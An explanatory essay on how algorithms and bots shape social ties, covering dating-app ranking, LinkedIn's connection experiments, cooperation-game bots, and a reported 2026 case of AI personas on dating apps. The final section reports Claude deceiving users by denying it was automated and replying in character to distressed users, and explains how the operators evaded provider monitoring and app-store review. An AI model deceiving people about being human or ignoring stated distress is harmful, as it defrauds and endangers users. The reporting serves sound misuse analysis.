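One objection to countering bias is that it also steers users. An app that quietly showed users more people of other ethnicities would be pursuing a social aim those users had not chosen, in a very personal part of their lives. Some people want a partner who shares their language or religion, or who has faced the same prejudice, and they may use ethnicity as a rough guide. If a company is allowed to override users' tastes for a good cause, it could also do so for a worse one.

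The objection is strongest when users have stated a preference. If someone answered "no preference", same-ethnicity suggestions override her answer, and the app can follow it by leaving ethnicity out of her ranking. Even then, leaving out ethnicity may change little, because location, education and past likes can carry much of the same information. Mutual recommendation has the advantage of not using ethnicity, but *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* leaves to further research whether remedies for popularity bias would also reduce discrimination.

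In the anonymous browsing experiment, white women became about 5% more likely to look at someone of another race when nobody could see that they had looked, but Bapna and colleagues found no significant change in whom they wrote to. On this limited evidence, showing people a wider range of profiles may change whom they look at more readily than whom they contact.

### Whether apps profit from keeping users single

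Dating companies earn most of their money while people are still searching. Çeldir lists advertising on Tinder and Bumble, subscriptions at eHarmony and Match.com, and payments to contact people on Coffee Meets Bagel. This income gives companies a motive to keep users single, but the motive alone is not evidence that they act on it.

The Korean simulation comes closer, since in it ranking for revenue produced a fifth fewer matches than was possible. Staff at such a company could reduce matches without wanting users to stay single, simply by choosing the ranking that sold the most messages.

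Reputation, however, gives an app a reason to produce more matches. In a second version of the model, users who match leave, but a high match rate attracts new members. The faster the app can grow, the closer its most profitable ranking comes to the one that produces the most matches. With no room to grow, the app goes back to ranking for immediate revenue. This would imply that large, established apps serve their users worse than young ones, but the researchers did not test this prediction on real companies.

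The company behind the Houston test is partly a counterexample. Its main stated objective was to maximise matches, and after the test it worked with the researchers to extend their ranking to more cities. Its previous ranking had favoured likes, perhaps by mistake rather than as a strategy. But a match does not make users leave the app and may well bring them back to talk, so a company can sincerely pursue matches and still have little reason to care whether they last.

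Ventresca (2024), in *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'*, reported that many TikTok users blamed the algorithm in Hinge's free version for their poor matches. Justin McLeod, the chief executive, denied that the app had an attractiveness score and called the free version "sacred". Outsiders cannot confirm either account. Matches can also get worse without any deliberate withholding, because an app that shows the most promising people first and never repeats a profile will have less promising people left for anyone who stays. The research supports the claim that revenue and good matches can conflict, but it does not document a company deliberately withholding suitable partners.

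### What Hinge explains

The Korean study suggests that apps be more open about how their algorithms work, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Hinge has gone some way towards this with a public page, *How We Connect Daters on Hinge*. The page says that in 2025 Hinge introduced a deep-learning system that estimates both whom a user might like and who is likely to like them back. The system uses stated preferences on age, distance, ethnicity, religion and relationship type, as well as past likes and matches. If either person has marked a preference as a dealbreaker and the other does not meet it, neither will see the other.

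If users skip a profile too quickly, the system may treat this as a sign that they dislike similar people. Users who answer "prefer not to say" to a question disappear from the feeds of anyone who has made that subject a dealbreaker. Liking nearly everyone, or hardly anyone, gives the system little to learn from.

Hinge also says that paying subscribers can set extra preferences, including height, family plans and politics. It argues that if everyone could set unlimited dealbreakers, everyone would have fewer people to meet. That is a fair point, but a subscriber's filter can also hide a non-paying user, who has no way of knowing.

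The page gives no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether a shared religion counts for more than a hundred past likes. It does not mention popularity, experiments on the ranking, or whether the system infers an ethnic preference from the likes of someone who stated none. Hinge's home page credits "an acclaimed Nobel-Prize-winning algorithm", which the page does not mention either. The phrase probably refers to the method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 for pairing people so that no two of them would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. That guarantee depends on knowing how each person ranks the others, which a dating app has to estimate.

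Hinge also says on its home page that its aim is getting people out on dates, "not keeping you on the app". It doesn't say on either page what its system counts as success when ordering profiles, which could be a like, a match, a long conversation or a date. If Amira used Hinge, she could read both pages and still not know why Carl came before Bruno.

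## LinkedIn's experiments on the connections of 20 million people

Dating apps seldom learn what happens to the people they introduce, but LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, can learn more because its members update their profiles when they change jobs. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) uses those experiments to examine which kinds of contact lead to new jobs.

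### How LinkedIn chooses whom to suggest

The suggestions appear under "People You May Know". According to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*, the feature draws on shared connections, profile information and the address books that users import from their email and phones. LinkedIn can therefore suggest someone partly because an old colleague uploaded a list of contacts.

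LinkedIn has too many members to compare every pair. Slides from a LinkedIn talk at QCon (2018), a software conference, show the system starting with a user's friends of friends and then scoring them. The score combines three estimates: how likely the user is to send an invitation, how likely the other person is to accept it, and how much the two would interact once connected. The first two resemble a dating app's predictions of mutual likes.

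LinkedIn also decides how much weight to give each estimate. Suppose it could show Farah, an accountant, either Greg, who works at the next desk, or Hana, whom she met once on a training course. Greg is almost certain to accept an invitation, so giving more weight to acceptance moves him up. A small change in the weights can alter how many near-strangers Farah sees.

The third estimate benefits LinkedIn as well as Farah, since members who interact more also use the site more. The abstract for QCon's *Nearline Recommendations for Active Communities @LinkedIn* describes predicting how a new connection would affect activity across the whole site. An older LinkedIn privacy policy, preserved in an undated copy as Xtra's *Privacy policy for Linkedin Sales Navigator*, lists "membership growth and engagement" among the aims of the company's research, alongside connecting people to economic opportunity.

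### Why acquaintances might matter more than friends

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that people find jobs more through weak ties (acquaintances) than through close friends. He based the theory on interviews with 100 people in the Boston area, according to Tufts Now's *Social Networks and the Job Hunt*. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear about the same vacancies, while an acquaintance in another circle may hear about different ones.

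Later studies of Facebook data by the economist Laura Gee and her colleagues found instead that strong ties were more closely associated with new jobs. But two accountants with forty shared contacts probably trained together and apply to the same firms. If one joins a firm where the other already works, their friendship may have had nothing to do with it. Similar bias can make weak ties look more useful than they are. Sinan Aral, a management professor at MIT and co-author of the LinkedIn study, told Scientific American (*A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*) that people who make many acquaintances may have other qualities that help them get better jobs.

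The LinkedIn researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. The first depends on how far two people's networks overlap. If *M* is the number of connections they share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the total number each has, the strength of their tie is

*M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2)

The bottom of the fraction counts everyone connected to at least one of the two people. It subtracts *M* to avoid counting shared contacts twice, and 2 because each person appears in the other's list. If Farah has 200 connections, Hana has 112 and they share ten, the strength is 10/300, or about 0.03. Two newcomers with 31 connections each who also share ten have a tie of 10/50, or 0.2, because ten contacts make up a much larger part of their networks. The researchers called a tie strong if it was above the median for LinkedIn before the test, and weak if it was below. For some results they used the number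 of shared contacts instead.

The second measure, interaction intensity, was based on how many messages the two people exchanged. LinkedIn could record this only after they had connected, so events during the test could influence it, unlike the overlap between their networks, which was already fixed.

### How random suggestions isolated the effect of a tie

LinkedIn ran the tests in two waves, each with several versions of the feature. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, others fewer.

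| | 2015 wave | 2019 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the test | Over 4 million | Over 16 million |
| New connections | Over 19 million | About 2 billion |
| Location | Almost all in the United States | Worldwide |
| Main outcome studied | Moves to a contact's employer | Job applications within three months |

Members in the 2019 wave also sent more than 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs. These jobs and the 2 billion connections are totals for the whole test period, and most would presumably have happened anyway. UPI (2022) nevertheless reported that the experiments "generated" them. On average, the 2019 versions changed the number of new connections per member by less than one compared with the standard version.

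LinkedIn could not force anyone to accept a suggestion, and people who accept many may differ from those who ignore them. The researchers therefore compared everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to another. In an invented example, two groups of 100,000 members receive different versions. The first forms 20,000 more weak ties than the second and later makes 40 more moves to a contact's employer. Because LinkedIn assigned the versions at random, the extra ties should account for the extra moves, at a rate of one move for every 500 ties. Economists call this method instrumental variables. The real versions changed strong and weak ties together, but in different proportions, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

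The calculation works only if the versions affected jobs solely through new connections. That is plausible because LinkedIn did not change its job recommendations or job search rankings in these tests, and members given different versions posted and sent messages at similar rates.

The researchers counted a job move when a member joined a company where a contact had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. The contact did not need to have helped or even known about the application. Some of these moves were surely coincidences, but those should be equally common in every group.

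### How much the ties mattered

The random variation in the experiments showed that weaker ties were more useful than strong ones, whereas simply comparing ties, as earlier studies had done, gave the opposite result. The chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell. *Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job*, an article by the researchers that the American Association for Physician Leadership republished, reports that a new tie with ten mutual contacts nearly doubled the probability of a job move compared with a tie with only one. Natasha Singer's New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, gave a similar ratio for moderately weak ties compared with strong ones. News reports that weak ties were twice as effective as strong ones left out that the weakest ties also did badly.

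These are large relative effects on a small probability. The estimated chance that a new connection would lead to a job move stayed below 0.5 per cent, so Farah would be unlikely to notice the difference one suggestion made. Across the whole site, however, if better suggestions raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points for each of the 19 million connections in the 2015 wave, they would lead to about 19,000 more job moves.

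The results for messages were different. Ties with the least interaction produced the most job moves and those with the most interaction produced the fewest, with little change in between. Both findings can be true because Farah can share ten contacts with someone she almost never messages.

One explanation for the inverted U is that a useful contact must both know about a vacancy and mention it. *Strength matters* (2017), an MIT thesis, found that people were more likely to pass job information to friends than to acquaintances. A close friend would tell Farah about a vacancy she already knows of, while a near-stranger might know of a new one but not mention it. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) reports the same inverted U in networks of very different sizes and origins, using a model of behaviour that spreads only when several contacts reinforce it. That makes the curve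 more believable, though a model cannot confirm how people on LinkedIn found their jobs.

The evidence for the curve is also narrower than "20 million people" suggests. The estimates of job moves come from the 2015 wave, because too little time had passed since the 2019 wave. When the researchers compared members rather than individual ties, they could not reliably distinguish the effects of weak, medium and strong ties. Members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than others and looked for work more actively.

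In the 2019 wave, weak ties led to more job applications overall, especially in industries that rely heavily on software or suit remote work. Strong ties led to more applications in industries with less software and fewer robots. In the MIT News article *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment*, Aral suggested that digital industries change faster, which makes a wide range of contacts more valuable, but he called for more research into the reasons. These differences are in applications, so they may not carry over to hiring.

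Dashun Wang, a Northwestern University professor who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it covered successes but not the rejections that came before them, when people rely on close friends for support. His colleague Brian Uzzi added that immigrants and disadvantaged groups often find it harder to form weak ties. A system that starts from friends of friends may do little for them, because people with few connections have few friends of friends. LinkedIn later changed the feature to help members with smaller networks, according to VentureBeat.

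### Whether anyone was worse off

LinkedIn did not notify members before it ran the tests, so two colleagues could open the same page and see different kinds of people without knowing that more than one version existed. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told The New York Times that some users seemed to have had "better access to job opportunities" than others, and that researchers needed to consider such long-term consequences. Catherine Flick, of De Montfort University, described the study as more of a marketing exercise, since it implied that people who want jobs should use LinkedIn more.

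Karthik Rajkumar, the LinkedIn scientist who led the analysis, answered that "everyone on LinkedIn was better off, and no one worse off", but the study cannot support that claim. Two of the 2019 versions led members to form fewer weak ties than the standard version did. The study found that weak ties led to more job applications, so some members probably applied for fewer jobs. People also compete for vacancies. If a suggestion helped Farah get a job, another candidate may have lost it, possibly someone who was not on LinkedIn.

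But LinkedIn has a better defence than OkCupid had for its false compatibility scores. It suggested real people and said nothing false about them, and members could still look for anyone else. Any of the versions would probably have been acceptable as the standard one, and nobody knew before the tests which would help most, so Michelle Meyer's argument for testing two acceptable policies against each other applies. Her argument helps justify running the tests, but not running them without telling members.

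The company also told The New York Times that it had answered its research questions "without any experimentation on members". That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes "large-scale randomized experiments" and reports millions of experimental subjects. Rajkumar's statement that the work used historical data is more accurate, because the researchers later analysed tests that LinkedIn had designed to improve its suggestions.

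Accounts differ on when researchers at LinkedIn and MIT had the idea of using the tests to study weak ties. The NZ Herald reported that it came after the first wave, which would put it before the larger wave in 2019. MIT News reported that the group developed the idea while Guillaume Saint-Jacques was a doctoral student and could "engineer" the experiment once he had joined LinkedIn. The timing affects how responsible the researchers were for the tests, since nobody can ask permission for an experiment that has already finished. It matters little for members, because LinkedIn assigned them a version at random regardless of how anyone later used the records. MIT's ethics board approved the study.

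Aral defended the tests as a way to give everyone a better algorithm. By September 2022, the study had not led to any changes to "People You May Know", but LinkedIn had used the findings in other features, including one that tells members when a contact is hiring. In a presentation with the same title as the paper, Rajkumar (2022) described Project Every Member, an internal LinkedIn programme that calculates whether each test widens or narrows inequality between members. He gave no such figures for the tests in the study.

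### Whether the terms of service count as disclosure

LinkedIn said it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and had been open with members through the section on research. The journal Science said it had understood that the experiments followed those agreements. In the privacy policy, LinkedIn reserved the right to use personal data to study workplace trends such as the availability of jobs. But Singer found no statement in this policy, or in the one for outside researchers, that LinkedIn itself might experiment on members. In the policy for outside researchers, LinkedIn promised that they would not be able to "experiment or perform tests on our members". A member who read both policies could reasonably have concluded that no such tests took place.

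The user agreement reproduced in LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), with wording from 2022 and 2024, is clearer about the suggestions. LinkedIn states there that it uses members' data to recommend connections "that may be useful to you". Farah can learn from this that software chooses whom she sees, and something about its purpose, but not that the company may vary her suggestions at random or that it might study the effect on her career.

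They are even weaker as consent. LinkedIn treats continued use of the site after its agreement changes as consent to the new terms, and tells members who object that they may close their accounts. For someone looking for work, closing an account could do far more harm than an unwanted test. Under the privacy policy dated November 2025, quoted in ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn Privacy Policy*, new terms similarly apply to anyone who keeps using the company's services, and the company may use personal data to "improve, develop, and provide" them. This wording is broad enough to cover almost any test without describing one.

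LinkedIn could have told members more without ruining the experiments. As at OkCupid, telling members which version they had could have spoiled the comparison, but LinkedIn could have put a note beside the suggestions saying only that it sometimes tests different versions. That would probably have changed few people's behaviour. Next to the note, it could have added a switch that kept a member on the standard version. Opt-outs would have made the sample a little less representative, but LinkedIn had 20 million people to study.

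## Bots and a trained planner that rearranged groups

LinkedIn's tests changed which contacts members made, and the researchers then looked at who moved to a new job. Two laboratory experiments rearranged the ties within small groups to make people more generous to one another. In the first, published in 2020, simple bots suggested whom players should drop or meet, and in the second, published in 2023, a trained AI system did. The 2020 experiment also compared people who did not know that software was steering them with people who did, which the company tests had not done.

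### The public-goods game

For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16. Each player began with ties to about four others, called neighbours. In every round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours, which cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each one 10 cents, or defected, which cost nothing and gave nothing. In a public-goods game like this one, the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does better by letting the others pay.

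Suppose a player called Ines has four neighbours, three of whom cooperate. She receives 30 cents whatever she does. Cooperating costs her 20 cents, so she gains 10 cents if she cooperates and 30 if she defects. Defecting always earns her more in a single round, but if everyone defects, nobody earns anything. If everyone cooperates, a player with four neighbours gains 20 cents.

Under these payoffs, two cooperators who share a tie each gain 5 cents a round from it. If one starts to defect, the other loses 5 cents a round and the defector gains 10. So if Ines cooperates, she has a good reason to drop the neighbour who gives her nothing.

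Players had some chance to do this without bots. After each round, the software picked about six of the 120 possible pairs and let one person in each pair break their tie, or create one if none existed, without the other's agreement. That person could see whether the other had just cooperated. The game lasted 30 rounds, but players did not know when it would end.

### What the bots' offers changed

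In most versions of the game, the researchers added 16 bots and tied one to each player. In three versions, the bots always cooperated and offered their players extra chances to make or break a tie with another person. Players could ignore these offers. Each version had eight groups.

| Bots' offers | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
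| Make or break a tie, at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offers to drop defectors raised cooperation, but offers to meet cooperators did not. The researchers also tried bots that made no offers and either always cooperated or copied their player's previous move. With these bots, cooperation declined much as it did without any bots.

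The groups that received offers to drop defectors happened to start low. If they had started at the average for all versions, about 68%, the same final rate would have been a rise of 11 percentage points instead of 19. They still finished 43 points above the groups without bots.

Players were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had many neighbours. Dropping a defector therefore encouraged a player to cooperate, because it left them with fewer neighbours and a larger share of cooperators among them. As cooperators gathered, they gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen in any other version.

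The friendlier offers had the opposite effect. A defector who accepted one gained another generous neighbour, while the cooperator, who had no say, gained a neighbour who gave nothing back. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, analysed a similar game in which both people had to agree to a new tie. Cooperators who made their decisions quickly accepted 92% of offers to link with another cooperator, but only 19% of offers to link with a defector. Given the choice, many cooperators in the 2020 game would probably have refused their new neighbours.

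### Hidden bots and identified bots

In most sessions, players did not know that bots were taking part. Each bot had a random label, such as "j2", just like a human neighbour. Shirado and Christakis then ran eight more groups with offers to drop defectors, and told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. They reported that players' awareness "did not undermine the efficacy of the bots".

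The researchers published this result as a graph, without percentages or a statistical test comparing hidden and identified bots. Cooperation rates typically differed between groups by about 13 points even in the first round, so comparing eight groups with eight others could easily miss a ten-point drop. The method still worked when the bots were identified, but it may have been less effective.

It probably survived partly because the offers did not depend on a false belief. A player who knew that an offer came from a bot could still see that the neighbour had defected, and still saved money by dropping that neighbour. OkCupid's false 90% scores, by contrast, would have lost most of their influence if users had known they were false. Players also could do little to act on any dislike of bots. They could not drop a bot or treat it worse than their human neighbours, so they could only refuse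 its offers, often at their own expense.

Other experiments have found that disclosing an AI can put it at a disadvantage when people can single it out. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could agree on a split without the third. All the players were human, but the software labeled some of them as AI to their opponents, without those players knowing. In groups that included both AI and human labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less than the others. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from receiving less in the deals they joined. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so a person who openly sends an AI to negotiate could get a worse deal because of the disclosure.

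The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which a cooperative bot elicited less cooperation once people knew it was a bot. But Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found no detectable effect from labelling one member of a four-player group as AI. Players in that game saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had given or respond to it separately.

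The disclosure in the 2020 experiment was also incomplete. Shirado and Christakis do not report telling players the bots' aim, although players could probably guess it after several offers to drop people who had just defected. They marked the bots' offers for the players who received them, but do not report notifying the people those players then dropped, so someone could lose a neighbour at a bot's suggestion without learning why. They tested disclosure with only this strategy, so they could not show whether identified bots would have done better or worse at introducing people.

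### A planner trained by trial and error

Shirado and Christakis wrote the bots' strategies themselves. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind let software find its own strategy. They kept the same payoffs and groups of 16, but shortened the game to 15 rounds and replaced the bots with a single "social planner". The planner could see the whole network and everyone's latest choice. After each round, it recommended ties to make or break, and players could accept or refuse.

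Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make actions that lead to high scores more likely. The planner began with random recommendations. If linking two cooperators tended to improve its score, it learned to recommend such links more often. The score combined players' money with a measure of the quality of the recommendations. The researchers chose this goal but did not tell the planner how to treat defectors.

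This kind of training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers built simulated players. They used data from human groups to estimate how readily the simulated players should cooperate and accept recommendations. They trained 30 copies of the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds each, then tested one of the best on 208 people. Another 560 people played in three comparison conditions.

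| Source of recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random choice | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule for separating defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5% in the first round, so only the planner improved on the starting level. The rule in the third row was modelled on Shirado and Christakis's strategy, yet cooperation declined under it. The two games differed in several ways, including their length and whether bots gave players money in every round. The rule still did better than a fixed network, but the large increase in the 2020 experiment may have depended on details of that game.

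### Why the planner could be friendlier

Shirado and Christakis described dropping defectors as a form of ostracism. The planner learned a gentler approach. It nearly always recommended forming links between cooperators and removing links between defectors. Early in the game, it also often recommended linking defectors to cooperators, but later it recommended breaking more of those links.

Cooperators came to form a well-connected centre, with defectors mostly around the edge. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so they could not have switched to cooperation simply because defection earned them less. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have contributed.

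The 2020 bots had also introduced defectors to cooperators, with disastrous results. The planner differed in how it treated the rest of each player's network. Suppose Ines is defecting and has ten neighbours, six of whom cooperate. Starting to cooperate would cost her 50 cents a round. The friendly bots would offer her an eleventh neighbour and do nothing about the four defectors. The planner would recommend breaking her ties to the defectors and, over time, might leave her with three neighbours, all of them cooperators. Cooperating would then cost her 15 cents a round. Her neighbours would have many ties to other cooperators, so they could better afford one person who gave nothing back.

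McKee and colleagues tested this explanation on another 14 groups. They wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner's recommendations using only players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. The rule worked about as well as the planner. A different rule produced a similar number of ties but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. A third created as many ties as possible and did worse still. The planner's success therefore depended on who was connected to whom, not only on the number of ties.

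Shirado and Christakis had already found, in a second experiment, that introductions could work in the right circumstances. They added a single bot with five ties to each of eight groups. The bot cut ties with defectors and formed ties with cooperators, then suggested that those cooperators drop any defecting neighbours. Once all of a player's neighbours cooperated, it offered to introduce another cooperator. Cooperation improved, and by the later rounds more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions. The planner tried to include defectors early, while the bot began by cutting them off. But unlike the friendly bots of the first experiment, both adjusted their offers to the players' circumstances.

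### What the planner's players knew

Players in the 2023 experiment consented to take part, read detailed instructions and passed a test on the rules. They knew they would receive recommendations and could refuse them. McKee and colleagues do not report whether the players knew that a trained AI was making the recommendations, or what it was trying to achieve. The researchers did not compare informed players with uninformed ones, so the experiment does not show how disclosure affects the planner's success.

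The researchers present the option to refuse as a protection for players' autonomy, and suggest that future systems might let people opt out entirely. Refusal gives a player some control, but she chooses only among the options the software has selected, and she cannot veto a recommendation made to somebody else.

A neural network's recommendations would also be hard to explain to the people receiving them. McKee and colleagues propose that a language model could put the planner's policy into words. It would be easier to use their simple rule, which an operator could publish in full with little or no loss of cooperation, at least if players behaved the same way after reading it. Later work on a related problem supports this approach. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied software that decided how to share out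 a common resource, without changing anyone's ties. A simpler, explainable version performed about as well as the trained planner and was more popular with players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this idea to networks and extracts readable rules from a trained planner, but its players were simulated.

Zhu proposes steering players according to how long they take to decide. In data from 1,462 players, defectors who hesitated were more likely to cooperate in the next round, so a system might introduce them to cooperators and leave more determined defectors alone. Zhu hopes this would make the steering more transparent, and the rule would be easier to state than a neural network's policy. But players might not realise that the system was timing them, much as Hinge users may not realise that skipping a profile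 quickly can affect whom they see next. If they knew, some defectors could hesitate on purpose to get more cooperative neighbours.

### From games among strangers to real groups

These experiments involved anonymous strangers who played for less than half an hour. They knew almost nothing about each other beyond who had just given them money, and they could end a tie without argument or regret. A friend who gives little for a month may be ill or short of money, and a system that treated her as a defector would recommend dropping her when she needed help.

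The games also made ending ties unusually important. Ines could not be generous to three neighbours and refuse the fourth, so dropping him was the only way to stop paying for him. Kobe University (2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 students in China that let players treat each neighbour differently. This increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game with a similar temptation to defect. People in real relationships usually have this freedom, so they may have less need for software that helps them cut ties.

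*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) is a better test of whether an institution can design real social groups. The study covered about 2,700 first-year students who entered the US Air Force Academy in 2007 and 2008. The academy puts new students into squadrons of around 30 who live, eat and study together. Its leaders wanted to help the weakest third, partly because about a fifth of students were on academic probation.

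The academy had assigned earlier students to squadrons at random, which let the researchers measure the effect of different classmates. Weaker students had earned better grades when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. Based on this, the researchers used an algorithm to sort a randomly chosen half of the new students into squadrons. It put weak students with many high scorers and moved many middling students into squadrons of their own. The other half went into random squadrons as before.

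The researchers predicted that the weakest students' grades would rise by 0.053 points, from an average grade of about 2.8 across all students. Instead, their grades were 0.061 points lower than those of similar students in the ordinary squadrons. This difference was only borderline significant on its own, but a simulation based on the earlier data produced a comparable negative result only once in 1,000 runs. The middle third's grades, which the researchers had not expected to change, rose by 0.082 points.

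The algorithm chose the students' squadrons, but the students chose their own friends. In a later survey, weak students in the designed squadrons reported a share of weak study partners 17 percentage points higher than weak students in ordinary squadrons did. Most of that difference arose because the algorithm had put more weak students in the same squadron. The remaining 4.6 points came from students' tendency to choose others like themselves. Strong students avoided weak ones, and weak students chose high scorers as study partners less often than the researchers expected given how many more were available. The shortfall was greater for friends.

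Only about a quarter of students gave usable answers, and they were recalling friendships from a year or two earlier. Carrell and colleagues also could not rule out that weaker students had needed the middling classmates whom the algorithm moved elsewhere. Either explanation would mean that the earlier data could not reliably predict what would happen when the academy deliberately changed the groups. Some of the earlier random squadrons had also had many strong and weak students but few in between, and weak students had generally done no worse in them.

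The paper does not say whether the students knew why the academy had put them in their squadrons. Telling them might have encouraged some to seek out stronger classmates, or embarrassed those the academy had identified as weak. But the plan's failure did not depend on students knowing its purpose, since they could undo it by choosing their own company.

This is the main reason for caution about applying the network games to friendship. In the games, accepting a recommendation immediately created a complete relationship, in which each cooperator gave the other person 10 cents a round. At the academy, a year of living side by side only gave people the opportunity to become friends. LinkedIn's suggestions did change real ties, but connecting on a professional network requires much less than studying together every week. Carrell and colleagues had hoped to recommend a method for predicting the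 effects of designed groups, but concluded that they did not know of one.

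## Dating apps filled with undisclosed AI personas

The bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment steered players towards or away from other people. On a network of dating apps exposed in September 2026, software also posed as most of the people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the case in a misuse report under the label GTG-15001. An app studio based in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run AI personas on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of roughly 94 per user.

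The targets were in the United States. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), points out that Anthropic does not name the studio or give the users' ages, sex or losses. The message counts are probably accurate, since Claude wrote the messages, but Anthropic had much less information about what users lost.

### What a user met on the apps

Suppose a man called Paul installs one of the apps. About three of every four profiles in his feed are Claude personas, and he has no way to tell them from the real people. Matches and messages use up a quota, and when it runs out he buys in-app coins to continue. The app also shows him likes and visitors, some of which the studio's software made up.

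When a user wrote to a persona, Claude answered without any human involvement. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The software could also supply a pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available, and it kept track of users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

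The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They were there mainly to reassure users. If Paul got one of them on a live call, he had good evidence that she existed, and he would probably become less suspicious of the other profiles too.

Even the workers did not write all their own messages. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. Her choice took priority over any automatic reply from Claude, which implies that Claude could answer for her when she didn't. So Paul could spend days talking mostly to software and then see a real woman on a video call. Anthropic describes the human quarter of the feed as recruited workers, so it may be that nobody Paul saw was looking for a partner.

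The personas seem to have been convincing. CNA's 2026 news report on the apps has a quote as its headline, *They did actually feel real*. Research also suggests that Paul would have had trouble spotting them from the text alone. In a 2024 study cited by Scientific American, people were only about 57% accurate at telling human writing from a machine's.

### Why each conversation looked like role-play

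An app developer gives a model its instructions in a system prompt, which the user normally does not see. On an openly labelled companion app, the prompt might tell the model to play a warm 29-year-old nurse and stay in character. The studio's prompt was much the same, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

The studio's version was a fraud because of facts outside the conversation. Paul had read an advertisement promising real people, he was paying to continue, and thousands of other users were getting the same treatment. The message "How was your shift? I kept thinking about you" could appear word for word on both apps, so a safeguard that analyzes only that exchange cannot distinguish them, however well it interprets the text.

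Content filters also miss romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds trust over weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment. They ran such conversations through three popular filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which detected none of them. These filters check for hate speech, threats and similar harms, but most of a romance scammer's messages are kind.

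An AI company could instead look for patterns across conversations, such as thousands of personas going through identical stages. The studio made this harder by buying access through resellers and rotating its accounts, so its traffic did not appear to come from one customer. It also divided the work among several companies' models. One wrote the conversations, another suggested the workers' replies and a third produced profile pictures, so no single provider could see the whole operation. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to the other AI companies and to Apple and Google. The studio had designed its apps to evade Apple's and Google's app store reviews.

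Monitoring across conversations also intrudes on honest users' privacy. People tell companion apps intimate things, and a company that searches those conversations for signs of fraud has to process all of them.

A single conversation could still have revealed more than Anthropic's account suggests. An instruction never to admit being automated is ambiguous, because it could also be meant to keep a character from spoiling an ordinary role-play by repeatedly mentioning that she is software. But if Paul sincerely asks whether he is talking to a bot, he isn't role-playing, and a model could answer him truthfully without knowing anything about the business behind the app. Gressel and colleagues found that models from every major vendor they tested lacked this protection. The models denied being AI even when the researchers explicitly prompted them to disclose it.

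Some users told the personas that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a small number of sampled exchanges, including some of these, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. Anthropic does not give the number or reproduce the conversations. These cases are more troubling than the rest because the usual explanation, that the model had no sign of anything wrong, does not apply. A refusal alone might have abruptly cut off a distressed person. Claude could have said that it was an AI and urged the user to contact someone who could help, which would have ended the deception when it was most dangerous.

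### Ashley Madison's fake women and Match's notices

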